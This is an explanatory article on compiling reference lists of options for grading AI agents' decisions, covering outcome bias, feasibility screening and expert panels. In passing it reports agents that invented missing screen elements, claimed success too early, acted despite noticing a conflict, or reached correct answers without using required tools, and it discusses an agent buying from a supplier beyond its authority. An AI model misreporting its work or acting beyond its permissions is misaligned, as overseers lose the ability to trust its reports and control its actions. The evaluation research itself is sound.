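# Building reference option sets for grading AI agent decisions

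## What a reference option set is and what it is used to grade

A reference option set is a list of the courses of action that were open to an AI agent in a particular situation. "AI agent" here means a system built on a language model that acts through tools, such as by placing orders or running code. Most tests of agents check whether the outcome was correct. A grader, who may be a person or another model, uses a reference option set to judge whether the agent overlooked a better option and how good its choice was compared with the alternatives. Few researchers have built such lists for agents, so most of the methods come from decision analysis (the discipline of structuring hard choices under uncertainty), information retrieval, and the techniques ecologists and database researchers use to estimate how many items they have not seen.

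Suppose an AI purchasing agent learns that a supplier will deliver three weeks late. It can wait and warn the customers, pay for air freight, order from a second approved supplier, or borrow stock from a sister plant. A broker that the company has not approved also has the goods, but the agent has no authority to buy from it.

### Good results and good decisions

If the agent borrows the stock, the van carrying it might break down. If it waits, the supplier might deliver on time despite predicting a delay. Either result would be a poor measure of the decision, because it depends partly on chance. Decision analysts consider this elementary. Stanford Engineering quotes Ronald Howard, the Stanford professor who pioneered the field, as saying that nobody can rate a decision by its outcome. Walls (2016), in *What's a Good Decision?*, adds a reason that matters more here: managers see only what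 happened under the alternative they chose, so they cannot tell from the result whether it was the best one. Walls defines a good decision as one that is logically consistent with the alternatives, information and values behind it.

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions, including a physician's decision to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the mean rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when it failed, although the odds were the same in both versions. The sample was tiny, and each student saw both versions. But in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with 692 people who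 each saw only one version, and the physician's decision was rated 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Even participants who said outcomes should not count showed the bias.

Seeing how the rejected options turned out would probably not help a grader, at least not by itself. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man takes a sure $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice 15.1 when they learned that the gamble would have paid nothing, and 9.3 when they learned it would have paid. A grader who replayed each of the purchasing agent's options once in a simulator could make the same mistake, because each result would be a single lucky or unlucky draw.

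Agents that learn from their own runs can make a version of this mistake too. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) built 256 synthetic tasks, each with two interchangeable tools, one with a clearly better record. A scripted run used the better tool and failed by chance, and a model wrote a lesson from that run. With the lesson in memory, new sessions of the same model picked the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% with an irrelevant note instead. Nakayashiki was studying what agents learn, and graders may behave differently. The design is still useful for grading because there were only two tools, each with a recorded success rate, so the scripted decision was known to be good before it was assigned a result.

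Outcomes are sometimes fair evidence. Baron and Hershey point out that a judge who does not know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably infer something from a disaster, and that a run of similar decisions is evidence about the odds. Nakayashiki's effect was about four times as large in worlds where the log included no statement that failures are independent. In those worlds, a recent failure could mean that the tool had developed a fault. A decision record gives the judge the missing information. It is a written statement of the situation, the goal, the date, and the available information, tools, budget and authority the agent had at the moment of decision. A grader who has this record has much less need to guess from the result.

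What the grader can then judge is the ex ante value of an option, meaning how good it was on what could be known when the agent decided. In the standard formalism this is an expected utility,

$$v(a) = \sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

where $s$ runs over the ways things might turn out, $p(s)$ is the probability of each on the information in the decision record, and $u(a,s)$ is how well option $a$ serves the goal if $s$ happens. For the late delivery, let the values be 20 points for waiting, 55 for air freight, 70 for the second approved supplier, 85 for the sister plant and 80 for the broker.

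Judging a decision by what was knowable at the time takes a list of the alternatives as well as an estimate of the chosen option's value. If the agent chose air freight, valued at 55 points, that would be the best choice available if the only alternative were to wait, but a poor one if the sister plant had stock to spare.

Some recent work on agents labels decisions by their outcomes. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a benchmark of judgment in long tasks, has a model search pairs of agent runs for a fork where one branch made the better decision, and requires that branch to also have the better outcome. The benchmark therefore excludes forks where the sounder decision led to the worse outcome, as well as any third option that neither run took.

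### What counts as an option

Psychologists do not agree on what "option" means. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, found four uses of the word. In one study of police officers, any statement relevant to the goal counted as an option, including "I think the suspect has a gun". In work on hierarchical reinforcement learning, an option is a bundle of smaller actions, such as making dinner. In problem-solving research, options are permitted steps, such as chess moves. In sports research, they are variants of a single movement, such as basketball throws with different speeds and spins.

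They propose that an option is a mental representation of a candidate for goal-directed action. Under this definition, an option can be impossible to carry out. Someone who plans to see a painting tomorrow, not knowing that the museum will be closed, has generated an option "with zero feasibility". The definition also excludes any course of action that nobody thought of.

In a reference option set, an option is a course of action the agent could take in the given situation, whether or not the agent thought of it. Kalis and colleagues would call most of these "possibilities". The psychological definition suits the study of how minds produce ideas, but it doesn't work for grading. If the purchasing agent never thinks of the sister plant, that definition doesn't count the sister plant as one of its options, so a grader can't fault the agent for overlooking it.

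Two points from their analysis apply here. First, options form a hierarchy, from "rent a cottage" down to "rent a cottage in France", so a list has to state its level of description. "Get the parts elsewhere" and "borrow 400 units from the sister plant by Thursday" should not be listed as competing options, because the second is a way of doing the first. Second, a list of everything physically possible would include irrelevant actions, such as standing on one's head. Decision Education Foundation's *Creative Alternatives* offers a workable filter. It defines a good alternative as one that is under the decision-maker's control, significantly different from the others, potentially attractive and doable. Below, a "serious" option is one that roughly meets these criteria.

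An option is feasible if this agent could take it under the constraints in the decision record. Using the broker is not feasible because the agent lacks the authority, though a human purchasing manager with wider powers might have used it. Limits on budget, time or tools can also make an option infeasible. The reference option set for the late delivery therefore contains the four feasible options and excludes the broker, however good its price.

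### Finding omissions and scoring choices

One use of the list is to find out which serious options the agent failed to consider. Write $L$ for the options on the list and $C$ for the options the agent considered, as far as its plan or reasoning shows them. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|C \cap L|}{|L|}$$

is the share of listed options that the agent had in view. An agent that weighed waiting, air freight and the second supplier scores 3/4. Recall treats every omission alike, so an agent that missed only the option of waiting would also score 3/4, although it missed nothing it should have wanted. It is worth reporting the names and values of the missing options next to the number.

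The other use is to score the choice itself. Regret is the value of the best option on the list minus the value of the chosen one:

$$\text{regret}(a) = \max_{b \in L} v(b) - v(a)$$

The relative grade places the choice between the worst and the best on the list:

$$\text{relative grade}(a) = \frac{v(a) - v(\text{worst})}{v(\text{best}) - v(\text{worst})}$$

For the late delivery the numbers come out as follows.

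| Option | Ex ante value | Regret | Relative grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and warn customers | 20 | 65 | 0 |
| Air freight | 55 | 30 | 0.54 |
| Second approved supplier | 70 | 15 | 0.77 |
| Stock from the sister plant | 85 | 0 | 1 |
| Unapproved broker | 80 | not feasible | not feasible |

Regret keeps the units of the value scale, so if the points stood for thousands of dollars, a regret of 30 would mean $30,000 of expected value forgone. The relative grade has no units. Doubling all the values, or adding ten points to each, leaves it unchanged, which makes it easier to average across different kinds of decisions. But it doesn't show the stakes. An option could get a grade of 0.54 whether the gap between best and worst was a few dollars or a factory shutdown. The grade is also undefined when every option is equally good, and it depends on which options are on the list. For example, air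 freight's grade would rise to 0.70 if the compilers had missed the sister plant.

Omissions and choices need separate scores because an agent can score well on one and poorly on the other. An agent that lists all four options and then waits has a recall of 1 but a relative grade of 0. Another might think of the sister plant at once and look no further, which earns a relative grade of 1 with a recall of only 1/4. The second agent saved effort but may also have been lucky, so whether it did anything wrong is debatable.

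Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, grades an agent without a list of reference options by estimating how closely its choices, over many problems, follow the expected utilities that a fitted model assigns to the alternatives. Helzner argues that a key of correct choices is often impractical, because experts are expensive and the key depends on which experts one asks. The method is useful where no one can agree on the right answer, but it takes the alternatives in each problem as given. An agent that compared waiting, air freight and the second supplier with perfect consistency would do well on this test even if it never considered the sister plant. Helzner's worry about experts is still sound, and it applies to the values in the table above as much as to any other key.

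### Fixed options and open ones

Some decisions have a fixed set of options. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) generates synthetic tasks in procurement, scheduling and pricing whose optimum a computer can find. In procurement, the agent sees a menu of deals and a budget, which define all the options, so no one has to compile them. The agent proposes a purchase plan in each of 100 periods. The environment rejects any plan that exceeds the budget, and for any other plan it returns the number of workers the purchases would support. The score is that number for the agent's best plan divided by the number for the optimal plan.

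A known optimum makes fine distinctions possible. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, one of the newest models in the test, averaged 99.6 out of 100 on the hard procurement tasks but reached the exact optimum in only 8 of 12. Fish and colleagues contrast this with VendingBench, a simulated vending-machine business that also scores profit but has no defined upper limit, so nobody can tell how much better an agent could have done.

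Scores also depend on where zero is set. The EconEvals procurement rule divides by the optimum, so zero is a plan that supports no workers, whereas the relative grade sets zero at the worst listed option. Waiting for the late supplier would therefore earn 20/85, or 0.24, under the procurement rule instead of 0. In scheduling, Fish and colleagues set zero at a random assignment of workers to tasks, and an agent can score below it. Procurement grading still differs from ex ante grading because its optimum depends on product qualities that the agent does not know at the start and has to learn by trial, so a low score can reflect poor exploration as well as poor choice.

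*Decision-Centric Research* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents RD-Bench, a test of research decisions that closes the list of options in another way. A program generated its 2,000 cases from rules, across ten types of decision. A question about the next action offers four candidates from a vocabulary of ten, and the rules determine the correct answer. The question lists every option, so the agent cannot miss one, but it also cannot earn credit for a better action outside the ten.

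Even when the list of options is complete, the answer key may not be credible. Zeng and colleagues had an independent model answer 60 cases without seeing the labels. The cases came from an earlier version of the benchmark with three decision types. The model agreed with the rules in 15 cases (25%), and guessing would have given about 23%. Their own small model, trained on the rules, reached 89.4% on the full benchmark. That is good evidence that it learned the rules, which is what Zeng and colleagues say the benchmark measures, but much weaker evidence that it makes good research decisions.

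The choice of a tool falls between these and open decisions. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) includes a prompt for grading whether a clearly better tool was available, which the grader can judge because it is given the tool descriptions. But a list of tools doesn't show all the agent's options, because one tool can serve several of them. The purchasing agent could use the same email tool to warn customers, order from the second supplier or ask the sister plant for stock.

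Benchmark designers often remove open decisions. *BixBench3* (2026), a benchmark of computational biology, prescribes the method for each analysis, because an agent that chose another valid method could get a low score merely for producing output unlike the published result. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) sends a task back for redesign if it turns out to have several reasonable solutions. Both policies make sense for testing whether an agent can carry out a task, but they exclude decisions like the late-delivery one, where several answers are reasonable, some are better than others, and the agent isn't given a list of options.

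For decisions of that kind, someone has to build the list. The compilers start with the decision record, which shows what the agent knew and what it had the money and authority to do, and use it to rule out candidate options. They gather options from experts, records of real decisions and many different models, then merge descriptions that amount to the same option. Next they estimate how many options the sources have missed, and check the list by withholding a source or planting options they already know about. Once the options have values, the compilers can use the list to grade decisions. They have to find out how much the grades depend on the list's size and make-up, and decide what to do when an agent picks an option that isn't on it. The list also needs continual upkeep because suppliers and approvals change, and it is no longer useful as a test once agents or graders have seen it where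 they should not have.

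## Stating the situation and screening out what the agent could not do

For the late delivery, the decision record might look like this.

| Field | What belongs in it | Late delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The result wanted, without a means | Fill this month's customer orders at the lowest total cost |
| Date | The moment of decision | Monday, 2 March, 9 a.m. |
| Information | What the agent had seen or could have looked up in time | Supplier's notice, order book, approved suppliers, stock figures for both plants |
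| Tools | Every action the agent's software allowed | Email, purchase orders, freight booking |
| Permissions | What it could do alone, and whom it could ask for more | Buy from approved suppliers; email the purchasing manager |
| Money | Spending limit | $12,000 above the original price |
| Time | Deadlines for the decision and the result | Decide by noon; 400 units due in ten days |
| Level of detail | How finely to distinguish options | By source and transport, not by carrier |

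The goal needs careful wording. "Get the supplier to deliver sooner" would rule out the sister plant before anyone had proposed it.

The information field has to separate what the agent could see from what came out later. *TRACE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this when improving an in-car assistant by studying its past runs. The model that reviews the runs is given both the expected answers and what the assistant saw, with each piece of evidence labeled. It can use all of this to find out what went wrong, but it judges the assistant's decisions only on what the assistant could see. The same labels would work in a decision record.

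### Why the record comes before the options

The compilers should lock the record before they ask anyone for options. Otherwise they might interpret the constraints loosely to admit an option they like. For example, if an expert proposes the broker and everyone likes the price, they may be tempted to stretch the rule about approved suppliers. If a suggestion exposes a real mistake in the record, the compilers should correct the record and screen every option again, not just the one that exposed the mistake.

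Knowledge of what happened afterwards is harder to keep out. Someone who remembers that the supplier delivered on time will rate waiting too highly, and a language model may have learned the outcome in training without anyone knowing. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) examines this problem in forecasting, where researchers ask a model about a past event as if it had not happened yet. If the model's training data run past the date of the question, text written after that date can carry the outcome into its forecast, even if the question never appeared in training.

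A little leakage does a lot of damage. Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked knowledge moves a forecast some fraction $w$ of the way from the honest probability to the true outcome. The remaining gap is $1-w$ of its original size. The usual score squares the gap, so the leak removes

$$1-(1-w)^2$$

of the model's error, which is 75% when $w$ is only 0.5. A similar pull would distort the values in a reference option set. Suppose waiting is worth 100 points if the supplier delivers on time and nothing otherwise. With an honest probability of 0.2, that gives the 20 points used so far. If the supplier did in fact deliver on time, a model with $w = 0.5$ would put the probability at 0.6 and value waiting at 60 points, above air freight.

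The standard check for leakage, which compares a model's scores before and after its training cutoff, doesn't work. Zhang and Stadie ran the same early-versus-late comparison on five leading models, using only questions that resolved after each model's cutoff. None of the models could have memorized the answers, but four still looked contaminated, because models have more information about times close to their cutoff. Date filters on web searches also let later content through, which *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) attributes to unreliable page metadata. It is safer to choose decisions whose outcomes came after the cutoff of every model involved, and to give contributors saved documents instead of a search engine.

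### What counts as available to the agent

Even a complete record does not settle what makes an option available. Decision theory ranks options but does not supply them. *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz, 2020) opens with a case that shows the difficulty. An agent believes its options are A and B, but they are actually A and C, and both B and C are better than A. It seems equally wrong to tell the agent to do C, which it doesn't know about, or B, which it can't do.

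In *Options and the Subjective Ought*, Hedden (2012) sets three conditions on what counts as an option. The agent must be able to take it, the agent must believe that it can, and any agent with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. To support the last condition, Hedden imagines two hikers with identical minds, each facing a raging creek that only one can ford. If both turn back, it seems unfair to criticize just one. Hedden concludes that options are decisions, such as deciding to ford the creek, rather than outward acts.

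Koon (2020) replies in *Options Must Be External* that this doesn't help. Any agent could have a mental duplicate who is about to be killed by an unseen bus and so can't do anything, which means that if duplicates must share their options, no agent has any. Koon keeps the ability condition and accepts that agents can be wrong about what their options are.

For grading, Koon seems right about ability. An agent can't place orders through a system that is down, whatever it believes. But ability alone isn't enough. Suppose the agent chooses the second supplier, worth 70 points, without thinking of the sister plant, worth 85. Its relative grade depends on the standard for availability and on where the agent could have learned about the spare stock.

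| Standard for an option | Stock figures in a system the agent could have checked | Stock figures out of the agent's reach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could do it | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| The agent believed it could do it | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The agent could do it, and could have found that out | 0.77 | 1.00 |

The ability standard penalizes the agent for overlooking stock it could not have known about. The belief standard never penalizes an oversight, a flaw it shares with the psychological definition of an option. The combined standard in the last row gives the sensible grade in both cases. It resembles a variant Hedden mentions in a footnote, which is based on what the agent ought to believe rather than what it does believe.

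The wording of an option also shouldn't assume knowledge the agent lacks. In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz discusses a physician with three drugs. One relieves the patient's symptoms. Of the other two, one cures and one kills, and she can't tell which is which. She is able to cure the patient, and no option has a better result, but she doesn't know how, so "cure the patient" is not a fair description of any option she has. "Order from whichever supplier will deliver on time" would have the same fault on the purchasing agent's list.

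"Get the parts from the second supplier" is a milder case, because it assumes that the order succeeds. Schwarz's robot example in *Objects of Choice* suggests a fix. The robot can send a command to move left, but it assigns a 0.2 probability to being stopped by a slippery floor or a glass wall. Its real option is to send the command, and the value of that option has to account for both outcomes. The entry should therefore read "place an order with the second supplier", and the 70 points should allow for the chance that the supplier fails to deliver.

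This approach could produce an endless list, since an order can be worded in countless ways. Schwarz faces the same problem in an example about someone deciding whether to eat a berry, and treats the many ways of picking it as one option because the choice among them hardly affects the expected value. The level of detail in the record should follow the same principle.

### The screening tests

As options come in, the compilers check each one against the record. They should note the reason for every exclusion so that others can dispute it. They should also keep feasible options even if they look poor, because the worst option on the list sets the zero point for the relative grade.

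The permission check comes first, partly because nobody should test a forbidden action by trying it. This check removes the broker from the options. Ordinary code can apply a definite rule, such as a list of approved suppliers. *Policy as Code* (2026) describes an agent built this way for CAR-bench, a test of in-car assistants with 58 tools and 19 policies. The tools' code enforces the fixed policies, so they don't depend on the model's recall. A rule like "avoid unreasonable expense" still needs a person's judgment.

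For the tool check, the compilers look for some way the agent could have carried out the option. This will catch suggestions that suit a human buyer but not this agent, such as driving to the sister plant to collect the parts. The danger is that they remove an option because the obvious tool is missing when another would do. The purchasing agent, for example, has no tool for transferring stock, but it can email the sister plant. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried to make tasks infeasible by removing the tools that every successful run had used. Annotators checked 283 of these tasks and rejected the "infeasible" label for 15. In 8 of the 15, a remaining tool could do the same job, such as a search engine in place of a dictionary. In 2 more, the user's request already contained what the missing tool would have looked up.

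The budget and deadline checks are arithmetic, but the totals must include every part of the option. Air freight at $9,000 is within the budget, but adding $4,000 of weekend overtime to unpack the shipment puts the option over. A supplier who needs three days to confirm an order and eight to ship it will miss a ten-day deadline.

The next check is for information. The facts the agent needs to carry out the option as worded must be in the record or obtainable before the deadline. Proposals written with hindsight can fail this check, for example by relying on a discount the second supplier announced a day later. Missing know-how can also make an option infeasible. Brennan and Southwood's *Feasibility in Action and Attitude* gives the example of delicate brain surgery, which may not be feasible for people without medical expertise even if it is the only way to save the patient.

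The slowest test is a dry run, in which the agent's software attempts the option in a sandbox, an isolated copy of its systems where no real order goes out. A dry run can reveal undocumented obstacles, such as an order form that rejects the second supplier's part numbers. One failed run is weak grounds for removing an option, because the agent may have carried the option out badly.

A correct answer also doesn't prove that a task was feasible. When Cheng and colleagues ran models on tasks they had made infeasible, many runs still ended in the correct answer. In 91 of the 100 such runs they examined, the model had used none of the required tools, perhaps because it had memorized the public dataset. Compilers should therefore judge a dry run by the agent's log of actions rather than its final message.

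An option that passes every test is feasible as of the date in the record. If the sister plant sells its spare stock a week later, that change belongs in a new version of the list, and the existing version stays as it is.

### Asking, looking things up and refusing

Some responses that seem to postpone a decision are options themselves. In *VenusBench-Mobile* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, the correct response to an unachievable request is a "Call User" action with an accurate reason. But in CAR-bench, the assistant should resolve an ambiguity itself where possible and ask the user only when necessary.

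The purchasing agent can't buy from the broker, but it can ask the purchasing manager to approve the purchase if the manager is likely to reply by noon. Suppose the manager agrees one time in four, and the delay from a refusal lowers the second supplier's value from 70 points to 64. Asking is then worth 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 64 = 68 points, slightly less than ordering from the second supplier at once. If the manager agreed half the time, asking would be worth 72 points and would be the better choice.

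Gathering information is also valuable because of the choices it leads to. Checking the sister plant's stock takes a minute and could lead to the best option on the list. Refusing to act belongs on the list too. For the late delivery, refusing amounts to waiting. It needs a separate entry only if stopping and reporting the problem would have different consequences from letting things run.

### What a screening error does to the grade

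Suppose the sister plant has no stock to spare. The main feasible options are then waiting (20), air freight (55) and the second supplier (70), and an agent that orders from the second supplier earns a relative grade of 1.00. If the compilers wrongly keep the broker on the list at 80 points, the same choice earns

$$\frac{70-20}{80-20} = \frac{50}{60} = 0.83$$

and its regret rises from 0 to 10. The agent loses marks for respecting the limits of its authority, while an agent that broke the rule and bought from the broker would get full marks.

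Removing a feasible option has the opposite effect. If the sister plant has stock, the second supplier should earn its original 0.77, with a regret of 15. But if the compilers remove the sister plant because they see no transfer tool, the second supplier's grade rises to 1.00 and its regret falls to 0. An agent that borrowed the stock made the best choice, but the grader won't find that choice on the list.

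Errors at the bottom of the list affect only the relative grade. If waiting is removed, air freight becomes the worst option and the second supplier's grade drops from 0.77 to 15/30, or 0.50, while its regret stays at 15. Removing air freight instead would change neither the grade nor the regret. The compilers can't know which options are best and worst until they have valued them all, so they should recheck the feasibility of those two then.

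### How well models recognize what can't be done

A long list requires many feasibility judgments, and the compilers may want a model to make them. Most of the evidence is about agents that should stop because their own task is impossible, which is similar to screening but not the same.

Cheng and colleagues gave nine models 1,036 infeasible tasks and told them to judge feasibility before starting. GPT-5.5 wrongly continued on 23.5% of the tasks, and the worst model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 73.9%. When one model planned and another carried out the plan, the best pair did so on only 2.6%. But they tested the pairs only on infeasible tasks, so a pair that rejected every task would have scored 0%.

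How often models refuse an impossible task depends on what makes it impossible. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 unsolvable planning problems for *Agent Planning Benchmark*. GPT-5 refused 80% of those with contradictory requirements, 75% of those with a missing tool, and only 40% of those with missing information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 72%, 16% and 19%, respectively. Both models are about a year old. These figures suggest that the check for missing information is a poor one to leave to a model.

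Prompting agents to check feasibility first helps at least some models stop when an instruction can't be carried out. Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, altered ordinary phone instructions so that they contradicted themselves or the screen, such as by telling the agent to press a red button when every button was blue. GPT-5 stopped correctly on 4.4% of the self-contradictory instructions and 1.1% of those that conflicted with the screen. When prompted to check feasibility first, it stopped correctly on 50.6% and 48.4%, and its success on feasible instructions stayed at 76.2%. Some agents mentioned the conflict in their reasoning but acted anyway. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes agents that invented missing screen elements or reported success too early. A model that only has to judge feasibility, and not finish the task, may avoid some of these failures.

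Newer models are not reliably better at declining to answer unanswerable questions. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested a search tool that returned a refusal for such questions instead of irrelevant passages. With this change, three agents declined to answer 83.7% of the time, up from 24.4%. The rate for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%, and an instruction in the prompt raised it to 17.3%.

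Tailored guidance can raise scores substantially, but perhaps less on new tasks. GPT-5.5 passed all three attempts on 59.9% of CAR-bench tasks, some of which lack a necessary tool, parameter or result. With guidance that Wu and colleagues had developed from earlier runs on the same tasks, it passed 94.5%. On the hidden test set, however, their entry used the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and scored 70%.

*MEGA-GUI* (2025) comes closest to screening, because the model only had to say whether each instruction was feasible. Of the 54 infeasible instructions, the most aggressive setting caught 78.0% and the most cautious caught 68.5%. The most cautious setting also wrongly rejected 3.3% of the 510 feasible instructions, so it missed about 17 infeasible instructions and rejected about 17 feasible ones. With error rates like these, a model should flag options for removal but not delete them. A person should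 review every flagged option, and also the unflagged options at the top of the list, where a missed broker would do the most harm.

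## Asking experts for options

The obvious people to ask for options are those who make the same kind of decision for a living. In the early 1980s, psychologists at the University of Oklahoma studied how complete such people's lists of options are, and to measure this they built something very close to a reference option set. Gettys argued in *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (1983) that decision theorists had refined their methods of choosing among options without first checking whether people could list them.

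### Twelve people's options in one tree

Engelmann and Gettys (1983), in *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, asked 12 psychology graduate students how their department could maintain its supply of talented, motivated graduate students, a problem they knew firsthand. The experimenters told them that a department committee would use their ideas. Each student listed actions aloud until they ran out, and the experimenter then asked them to continue until they ran out again. A typical session took about 90 minutes. For the next week, the students wrote any further ideas in a log book.

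The group came up with 364 actions in the first session and 28 more during the week. Two people independently searched these 392 for duplicates and merged actions only when both judged them to be the same, which left 180. This cautious rule left near-duplicates in the final list, such as separate entries for faculty and for major professors keeping abreast of everything a student does.

Engelmann and Gettys arranged the actions in a tree of limbs, branches and twigs. "Offer a writing seminar" is a twig on the branch "improve departmental curricula", which belongs to the limb "educate students and faculty". The tree has 5 limbs and 36 branches. This structure works well for options that are ways of carrying out other options, because compilers can count at whichever level the decision record specifies.

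The students then valued the actions with the Simple Multi-Attribute Rating Technique, which scores an action on several attributes and takes a weighted average:

$$U(a) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,x_k(a)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $x_k(a)$ is the score of action $a$ on attribute $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that attribute. The attributes were the number, quality and motivation of the students, and the cost. Each student gave the most important attribute a weight of 100 and the others 100 or less. Each student also sorted 180 cards to find the 60 best actions and scored those. Each branch's value was that of its best twig. "Give students more money" had the highest value, 60.7, and 10 of the 12 students had thought of it. The median branch had a value of 37.8.

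Scoring only the top 60 isn't enough for a relative grade, because the worst option must be valued as carefully as the best. It makes sense when the goal is to find good ideas.

The tree let Engelmann and Gettys compare each student's ideas with everyone's pooled ideas. The best student named actions on 26 of the 36 branches (72%) and the worst on 8 (22%). Coverage was much lower when measured by distinct actions instead of branches. The average student named 26 of the 180 distinct actions (14%), and the most prolific named 63 (35%). Any report of coverage should therefore include the level of detail used.

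Engelmann and Gettys also used a score that takes value into account. It adds up the utilities of a person's best actions, up to ten, and compares the total with the same sum for the whole tree. A student who missed only weak ideas would lose little, and the best student came close to the maximum. They warn that the total measures how many high-value actions the person thought of, not the utility of the list.

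They call the pooled tree "optimal" but treat it as a lower bound, because more people would have added more actions. If the full tree had 45 branches, the best student's coverage would be 58% rather than 72%. The percentages are also inflated because the pool includes each student's own ideas, so an action that only one student proposed still counts toward that student's coverage. An AI agent graded against a human panel doesn't have this advantage, because its ideas aren't in the pool.

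### Is it expertise that matters?

The graduate students named about twice as many actions as undergraduates had in an earlier Oklahoma experiment, but the undergraduates had worked on a different problem. Engelmann and Gettys therefore gave the same 12 graduates and 12 undergraduates a problem on which neither group was expert. They asked what a Canadian student at the university could do if he had too little money to live on and immigration rules forbade him to take a regular job.

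The graduates proposed 213 actions and the undergraduates 127. The average graduate covered 8.0 branches of the tree for this problem, against 4.9 for the average undergraduate. The graduates' median score on a test of naming alternative uses for common objects was 56.2, against 30.0 for the undergraduates. Scores on that test correlated with performance on the problem at 0.43 or 0.49, depending on the measure of performance.

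Engelmann and Gettys suspect that the graduates did better in both experiments more because of divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas, than because of expertise. They point to earlier studies in which car mechanics and curriculum advisers did nearly as badly as novices when asked for possible explanations of a problem in their own field.

This is suggestive, but 12 people per group is a small sample, and the graduates had already spent an hour or more on a similar task in the first experiment. Nobody compared experts with non-experts on a problem that called for expertise. Engelmann and Gettys consider the effect of expertise unsettled and recommend a study that matches the two groups on divergent thinking.

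A more recent paper, *Can Novices Create Alternatives of the Same Quality as Experts?* (Siebert, 2016), did find that people with more experience of an important decision created better alternatives. But prompting people with their objectives also improved quality, for experienced and inexperienced people alike. Siebert concludes that prompting can substitute for experience in some kinds of decision.

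### Prompting with objectives

An objective is something the decision-maker wants from the decision, such as a low cost or an early delivery. Prompting with objectives means asking how to achieve each one in turn. A purchasing manager who asks only how to get the parts quickly may think of air freight and stop there. Asking how to get them cheaply is more likely to bring the sister plant to mind.

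In *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, Siebert and Keeney (2015) studied how well people come up with alternatives for decisions that matter to them personally. When the full set wasn't obvious, participants identified fewer than half of their alternatives. The ones they missed were on average as good as the ones they named, so a short list may leave out some of the best options. In four further studies, using objectives as prompts increased both the number and the quality of the alternatives.

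A different experiment seems to point the other way. In *The shape of option generation in open-ended decision problems*, Srinivasan, Acierno and Phillips (2022) asked 477 people for six or eight options in each of several everyday predicaments, such as a friend arriving at a concert without his ticket. The first options were similar from one person to the next, and people rated their own first options highly. Later options varied more, and people rated their own lower.

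The two findings can both be true. Srinivasan and colleagues set a quota, and some participants padded their lists to meet it. One, asked about a friend whose arm was trapped in a crevice, offered "daydream" as the fifth option. But an option that one person overlooks altogether could be the first that occurs to someone else. Compilers should expect some filler in long lists, but they shouldn't discard an option just because it came late. Longer lists also add variety, because if many experts each give only their first two ideas, they will mostly give the same two.

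Prompting experts with objectives works only as well as the list of objectives, and people forget objectives too. In three studies, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students what they wanted from a business school or a summer internship, then showed them a master list. The students had not named about half of the objectives they then recognized as their own. Even the 28 internship seekers who had a week to think named only 6.8 objectives on average, then recognized another 7.9 on the list.

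Bond and colleagues also describe a real case with 12 executives of a new software company owned by the disk-drive maker Seagate. Interviewers spent about an hour with each executive, prompted them about customers, employees and shareholders, and let them revise the results. The combined list had 39 objectives. The average executive had named 14 of them (36%), and only one had named more than half. Yet when the managers saw the full list, they agreed that it represented what the company wanted. The objectives used as prompts should therefore come from several people, not just from whoever wrote the decision record.

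### Running a panel

These studies suggest a way to collect options from experts, but nobody has tested the whole procedure on decisions made by AI agents. Some of the evidence is about objectives and may not fully apply to options.

The panel needs people who know the decision from different positions. For the late delivery, these might include a purchasing manager, a planner at the sister plant and someone who books freight. If Engelmann and Gettys are right about divergent thinking, one or two inventive outsiders would also be worth including. The panel should exclude anyone who knows how the delivery turned out.

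The number of experts depends on how rare an option the compilers want to catch. If a fraction $p$ of suitable experts would think of a given option, and the experts work independently, a panel of $n$ misses it with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

Asking 5 experts gives at least a 95% chance of finding an option that half of all experts would think of. Reaching the same chance takes 14 experts for an option that one in five would think of, and 29 for an option that one in ten would think of. In practice these numbers are minimums, because experts with the same training tend to miss the same options.

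Each expert lists options alone from the decision record, without seeing the agent's choice or anyone else's suggestions. Even a few examples can make a list less complete. In Bond, Carlson and Keeney's *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010), students who saw four sample objectives before making their lists later recognized 10.8 objectives they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who saw none. The samples may have fixed their attention on one part of the problem.

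Once the experts run out of ideas, the compilers prompt them with the pooled objectives one by one. Prompting them earlier could narrow their thinking, just as an example can. Bond and colleagues similarly recommend using categories of objectives, but only after people have listed all the objectives they can on their own.

It is worth asking experts to try a second time, but the wording of the request matters a great deal. In the largest of their 2010 experiments, Bond and colleagues asked 295 business students to list their objectives for an internship. The students listed 6.4 on average. The researchers then asked them, in one of six ways, to add to the list.

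| Request | Objectives added |
|---|---|
| Review the list and add any that are missing | 0.55 |
| Add any, after a warning that people usually miss more than half | 2.77 |
| Add at least three, after the same warning | 3.08 |
| Add at least six, after the same warning | 3.90 |
| Add at least nine, after the same warning | 4.87 |
| Add any, after the same warning, with four categories as a guide | 3.56 |

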